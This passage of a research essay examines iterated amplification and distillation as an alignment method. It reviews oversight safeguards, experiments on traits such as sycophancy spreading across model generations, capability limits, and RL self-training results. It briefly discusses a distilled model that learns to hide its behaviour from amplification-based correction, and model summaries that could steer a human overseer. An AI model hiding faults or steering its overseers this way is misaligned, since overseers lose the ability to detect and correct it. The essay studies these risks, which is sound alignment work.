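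The calculation also assumes that the model's account of its reasoning is honest and comprehensible. The FAQ doesn't guarantee that the account will be honest, and it calls producing comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary reasoning a major open problem.

Penalties also don't help if one unaudited action does irreversible damage, so Christiano also wanted to rule out catastrophic failures on every input. Developers could have an adversary search for inputs that cause them, try to prove that none exist, or inspect the model's internal workings. All of these methods are incomplete. For example, an adversary might need twice as long to find each further failure, and some that it missed would eventually occur in the real world. Christiano considered this difficulty one of the most likely reasons that alignment with ordinary machine learning could prove impossible. He expected the methods to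 work much better with an overseer significantly smarter than the model, and he hoped amplification would provide one. The main safeguard on distillation therefore depends on amplification working.

The safeguards also have to leave developers able to compete with others who may skip them. In a comment on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post, a reader, Ofer, argued that developers who can use any training method will probably build much more capable systems than developers restricted to methods they can trust. Ofer imagined OpenAI building a generally capable AI as fast as it could on $10 million a year, and estimated how much longer it would take to build an aligned one using amplification and safe supervised learning.

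| Time needed, compared with the unrestricted system | Ofer's probability that this would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3% |
| 2 times | 5% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 60% |

Ofer's expectation that unrestricted systems would do much better was only a prior, and Ofer knew of no strong evidence either way. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he gave the basic strategy perhaps as much as a 50% chance of eventually training harmless agents that matched the best reinforcement learning of a certain type. But he also told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would leave the approach "almost totally doomed", so safety alone would not meet his standard. Christiano was discussing the amount of computation and Ofer was estimating development time, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Ofer thought amplification might be the most promising approach available and expected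 it to need support from governance, possibly including limits on who can buy large amounts of computing power.

### What repeated copying does to a trait

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, 2026) tested whether traits persist or grow when language models learn from earlier models. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a tendency to give harmful advice. They then trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one. In the main experiments, every new model started from the same original weights, so a trait could survive only through the text. Another language model scored each trait out of 100, and the researchers counted a trait as growing if its score rose at least 15 points above its initial level in the fourth round or later.

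Most traits stayed constant or faded. When the models learned from free-form documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs, which covered three of the seven traits. When they learned from conversations, growth was rare and fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that began with 24 examples of the trait, though the final model produced mostly lucky emojis. Adding two more examples made the trait fade almost to zero by the sixth round. The growth also never recurred when the researchers repeated the original run ten times with the same first model and different random seeds.

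With preference training, by contrast, traits grew reliably under a wide range of settings, often while the answers remained fairly coherent. Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, starting from the predecessor's weights. When every round restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared.

Roe and colleagues also cite other studies that give less reason to trust plain copying. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that a political bias grew when GPT-2, an early language model, was trained repeatedly on its own political texts. Also in 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that beliefs can pass between models even when the training data contain no reference to them, so inspecting the data for a bad trait may not stop it from spreading.

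The Chicago experiments test copying without amplification. The researchers did not combine many calls to a model into a more capable system before training the next one, and they had planted the traits themselves and knew how to measure them. The results are still relevant to distillation. If sycophancy fades when models copy one another, that is good, but corrigibility might fade too. The setting in which traits grew also somewhat resembles Christiano's plan. According to the FAQ, imitation mainly gets each new model started, and most of the assurance of alignment comes from rewarding behaviour that the amplified system approves of. But in the experiment the predecessor's answer was automatically treated as the better one, while in Christiano's scheme a more capable system would judge each answer and could reject an unwanted trait.

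### Losing alignment and restoring it

If copying loses good traits as well as bad ones, distillation will not preserve alignment perfectly. Alex Mennen's *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (2018) proposed a weaker condition, that distillation may reduce alignment as long as the next amplification corrects any resulting problems.

Mennen separated alignment from capability in Go. A weak player that is trying to win is aligned but not capable. If a program uses tree search to reach positions that its value network rates highly, but those ratings are more or less arbitrary, it may be very good at steering the game, but it isn't trying to win. AlphaGo Zero has a similar problem on a small scale whenever it overrates a bad position, because its search then looks for ways to reach that position. It recovers by learning that the positions that follow are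 worse than it predicted. Mennen concluded that search improves both alignment and capability, while training the network to copy the search loses a little of each. The method works because the gains are larger than the losses.

This condition is much weaker. Suppose each distillation adds one unit of misalignment. If amplification removes none of it, the total reaches 100 units after 100 rounds, but if amplification removes half of the accumulated misalignment each round, the total never rises above two. This works only for faults that amplification can detect, so it would not help with a distilled model that had learned to hide what it was doing.

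In Go, the results of finished games eventually correct a bad rating. Iterated amplification has no such results, so Mennen relies on the human overseer to restore alignment. Distillation replaces the model in every round, but a person can take part in each new amplification. That person can restore only what they recognise as missing. Armstrong pointed out that as the models become more capable, the overseer has to rely on them to summarise information and predict the effects of each policy. A summary can push the overseer towards a particular decision even if every statement in it is true. A bias shared by all the copies would be enough to cause this, even if they didn't conspire.

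## Does capability actually grow?

Preserving alignment at every step would be little use if the system soon stopped improving. In his 2016 post, Christiano defined two terms, reachability and obstruction, to discuss how far improvement can go.

### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano begins with a set 𝒜 of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as those a ten-layer neural network can compute. An amplified policy is usually too slow to be in this set. He writes A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in every situation they expect to arise in practice. This ordering doesn't rank every pair of policies, since one assistant may be better at arithmetic and another at translation.

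A policy C is reachable from A if one of two conditions holds:

- A⁺ ⪰ C; or
- 𝒜 contains a policy B that is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

In other words, a chain of efficient policies runs from A to C, and amplifying any policy in the chain produces a policy at least as good as the next one. Each link corresponds to one round of amplification and distillation. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅, the policy that does nothing.

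An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower set 𝓛 and an upper set 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never gives a result as good as any policy in 𝓗. Whenever some policy is unreachable, an obstruction exists. Christiano therefore recommended looking both for obstructions and for amplification schemes that overcome them.

He gives an artificial example. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function f, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn its value for a string is to read the string to the person, at one bit per second, and ask. If the amplification procedure lasts a day, nobody can read out more than 86,400 bits. Nobody can therefore learn the value for a string of 86,401 bits, because f is random and its values for shorter strings give no clue to it.

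Adding more copies or rounds doesn't help. Let 𝓛 be the set of all policies that someone could implement by looking up f for strings of up to 86,400 bits. These lookups are also enough to simulate the person's part in the procedure, so amplifying a policy in 𝓛 gives another policy in 𝓛.

Whether this matters depends on what f contains. If its bits are meaningless, nothing is lost. If they describe the person's values, the system will understand those values incompletely, much as someone may have to live in a city for a year to learn whether they like it. Christiano thought this was tolerable because a system could do well knowing only that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control and don't want to fall behind competitors, and it could learn the rest later. He accepted that until then it would have to be very cautious or risk doing terrible things. The worst case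 is that f contains knowledge about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A system trained some other way might have that knowledge and outcompete the amplified one.

Chris Leong, commenting under the post, objected to the definition of reachability. A chain can pass through a policy that is worse than A⁺, and amplifying a worse policy may give a better result than amplifying a better one. For example, one model might answer more questions by itself while another makes better use of hints from its copies. A policy can therefore be reachable without anybody knowing which policies to amplify on the way, and Leong doubted that choosing them was tractable. Christiano's strict ordering weakens the objection, because a better policy must be at least as good in every situation, which could include using a hint. But Leong's problem remains when developers compare models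 by average performance, as they usually do.

### What an unlimited number of rounds could do

Let H be a person working for a day with every tool except A. The first amplified policy, ∅⁺, uses only H. The next, ∅⁺⁺, uses H and ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ consists of H, ∅⁺⁺ is just a larger arrangement of the same person's work, as is every later policy. Under some simple mathematical assumptions, Christiano expects the sequence to converge to a policy Ω that further amplification leaves unchanged.

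Ω is very similar to HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealised, unbounded tree of people who each answer a question with help from the people below them. No computer could run Ω, but it sets an upper limit, since no number of rounds will produce a policy that can do something Ω can't.

Christiano tested this limit by supposing that H has never encountered calculus and the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. The obvious approaches require at least one copy of H to understand the theory, but a copy may be unable to learn it in a day, whatever it reads. In that case, the understanding would have to be spread over many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem" and offered no solution.

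Yudkowsky's 2018 critique includes a similar case, in which the agents are smart but start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. He asked how a system of these agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. The Hessian is a table of how the slope of the network's error changes as its parameters change. The method uses this information without writing out the table, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Yudkowsky chose the example because he knew of no metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it.

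The agents could in principle act as the parts of a computer and run a program that understands calculus, but Yudkowsky ruled this out because it would be the Chinese Room Bureaucracy again.

A physicist who works on a problem for thirty years also divides it into parts and solves them one at a time, so decomposition alone can't be what makes these cases hard. But the physicist keeps a lot of understanding that never gets written down, while each new copy of H has only the notes and the answers it can ask for. Whether amplification can solve these cases depends mainly on how much of that understanding notes and subquestions can replace.

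Christiano hoped to settle this disagreement about decomposition by experiment. Machine learning in 2018 was far from being able to invent algorithms, but he thought amplification could do things that looked to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the full loop on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person who decomposes the questions. In one task, the model gets a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and must predict where an item will be after, say, 13 moves. The decomposer uses the model to find where the item will be after 6 moves, then where an item in that position will be after 6 more, and looks up the last move. At first the model's answers are random, so the decomposer can answer only questions about two or three moves, which it can do with lookups alone.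 Once the model has learned to answer those, the decomposer can use it to answer slightly harder ones.

The shortest-path task, in which the model finds the distance between two points in a network, works more like a search. The decomposer gets two candidates for the first step, queries the model for each one's distance from the destination, and keeps the closer one.

The model learned all five tasks nearly as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the decomposer, depending on the task, because a second model learned to imitate the decomposer and decomposed most of the questions in its place.

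Nobody scored the final answers during training, so the loop can work without an external objective. But the tasks supplied much of what a score would provide. The lookups always returned the truth, and the decompositions were correct, so the only errors were the model's own. Even these add up, because if the model answers each of two subquestions correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 96% of the time.

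Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can decompose interesting real questions or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would use. They also had to choose training questions that covered every subquestion the decomposer might ask, which would be much harder outside a toy problem.

They were optimistic because the copies only need to help a little. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the next model has something to learn. Human organisations often outperform individuals by much more than that, and copies of a model have no internal politics. This is a good argument that one round would help, but continued growth depends on the size of the gains in later rounds. Fifty successive gains of 10% would multiply performance by about 117, but if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the previous one, the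 total improvement levels off at about 21%.

### People as decomposers

Several trials tested whether people can do the work that the hand-coded algorithm did in 2018. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes one that ran from September to November of that year. Each participant spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed their notes and code to somebody new. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled spending the full ten minutes reading a ten-page document. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organiser thought the trial supported few conclusions, because the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the inefficiency.

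Ought ran its own trials to learn whether iterated amplification and related methods were viable (*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*). Ought (2020) asked people to judge arguments rather than solve problems. Christiano had suggested in 2016 that judging arguments would involve most of the same difficulties and might be easier to study.

An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. The judges never saw the review, and each saw only one step of the argument. If they found any step unlikely to be valid, the system rejected the whole claim.

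Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the system accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the rules for combining the judgments after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. The results did not show whether two levels of argument worked better than one, which is the comparison that matters most for growth.

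The errors resemble those Dai worried translators would make if they saw only a few words at a time. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to convey. Ought expected larger trees to help with cases like this, and hoped eventually to show that accuracy rises with depth.

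Language models now make much larger trees practical. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system close to Christiano's universal scheme, in which a model treats a long prompt as data in a programming environment and can call other models on parts of it. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to work this way by imitating one with 480 billion. They collected 2,250 attempts by the larger model and kept 1,072, discarding those that scored zero or ended after a single turn. They expected the main difficulty to be learning when and how to delegate, since the delegated questions are ordinary requests. This training can pass the skill of decomposition from a strong model to a weak one. But it doesn't test whether a model can improve itself by decomposition alone, because the skill came from the stronger model and the researchers used benchmark scores to select the attempts.

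### One attempt or many

Most of the recent evidence on self-improvement comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. To distinguish the two, they measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

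If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. The model's average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%.

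*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set, and for 24 of those problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning.

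Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025 with ProRL, which trains a model for much longer on varied tasks and limits how far it drifts from a reference copy that is periodically reset. According to Strozzi's *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), ProRL improved results at every number of attempts and solved some problems that the base model never solved. Strozzi warned that a model may appear unable to solve a problem only because it was sampled too few times. In Strozzi's own experiments, some types of task that looked impossible in samples of five or fewer were solved 5–38% of the time in larger samples.

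*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to get beyond the base model with ordinary training of this kind. A common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its reward is above average, and training makes that attempt more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. AlphaGo Zero did not have this difficulty, because every game has a winner.

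Cai and colleagues had a teacher write solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability, trained the model on them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base model, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. So training can extend what a model is able to solve, but in this experiment it did so only with the teacher's solutions.

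A model may also learn a long solution gradually, if its parts are useful separately. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) proved in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* that a model can learn a problem efficiently from checks on final answers alone when getting an intermediate step right gives a clear advantage. Without that advantage, training may settle on a poor way of combining the steps, and in some cases the quality of the base model determines whether it does. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, the hand-coded decomposer supplied the steps.

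### When a better model amplifies worse

Strozzi removed the teacher. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote short programs that transform text, an exact checker kept the ones that worked, and the model trained on those. Strozzi ran two rounds of this on easier and harder sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Attempts | Starting model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
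| Easier | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts, the starting model beat the self-trained one in all four training runs. The average gain at eight attempts also shrank between rounds, from 7.2 to 1.9 points on the easier tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones.

A model with 64 attempts and a checker is an amplified system. Training made the model better on its own but made this amplified system weaker, which supports Leong's objection that a worse policy can amplify better. In AlphaGo Zero, however, training the network also made the search stronger. Strozzi's evidence covers one small model, one kind of task and two rounds, and the checker did not reward the model for exploring unfamiliar solutions. ProRL may have done better because its training was longer and covered more varied tasks.

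*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault in agents that do household and crafting tasks in text-based simulations. The methods it studies give a model a summary of an earlier attempt, which helps it act better, and then train it to act that way without the summary. This resembles Christiano's preprocessing scheme, in which one copy of an agent writes a hint for another. After three cycles, one existing method performed worse than it had after the first cycle in all six settings, and another did so in five. In one setting, an agent's success rate rose from 57% to 67% after the first cycle, then fell to 41% by the third.

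The agents were also getting worse at using the summaries, so each cycle had a weaker teacher than the last. Jin and colleagues concentrated training on the steps where a summary changed the model's behaviour most, and added a penalty for losing the ability to use summaries. The same agent then improved in every cycle and finished at 78%, so at least part of the decline came from a fault in distillation that better training could fix. Three cycles are too few to show where the improvement would stop, but the result suggests that distillation should preserve a model's ability to benefit from help as well as its performance without help.

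### Why laboratories train on checkable answers

Wei Dai has suggested that AI companies rely on checkable answers because pure amplification stalls. Language models have learned from nearly everything people have written, yet they don't seem to reason well enough to improve indefinitely by thinking about their own conclusions. Dai asked whether the problem is with the models, with human reasoning (in which case HCH would never have worked), or with reasoning itself.

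One reply was that reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. Thinking longer won't let anyone predict the weather far ahead if the measurements are too coarse, and it is often easier to make an observation than to work out the answer. This is a realistic version of Christiano's random function, where no amount of thinking could supply the missing information either. It is a reason to expect limits in some subjects, but there is little reason here to expect them in mathematics, where most of the difficulty is in working out what follows from known facts.

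The same reply pointed out that training on checkable answers already compresses long thinking into short, much as on Ord's ladder. But the checker determines which reasoning the model learns from, as the game's result does in Go. The companies' choice is also only weak evidence that pure amplification fails, since they would prefer a reliable, easy-to-run checker even if amplification worked fairly well without one.

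AI systems have become much more capable since 2018, and training on checkable answers accounts for much of their progress in mathematics and coding. Experiments on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters don't establish a limit on what this training can achieve at the scale of the leading laboratories. The success of this training shows that a loop of long thinking and distillation can greatly increase capability when answers can be checked, but Christiano's proposal was meant for questions whose answers can't be.

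A more direct test would keep the 2018 design, in which the researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. It would replace the hand-coded decomposer with a language model and use questions that nobody knows in advance how to divide. If accuracy kept rising over many rounds, that would be evidence that decomposition can substitute for a checker.
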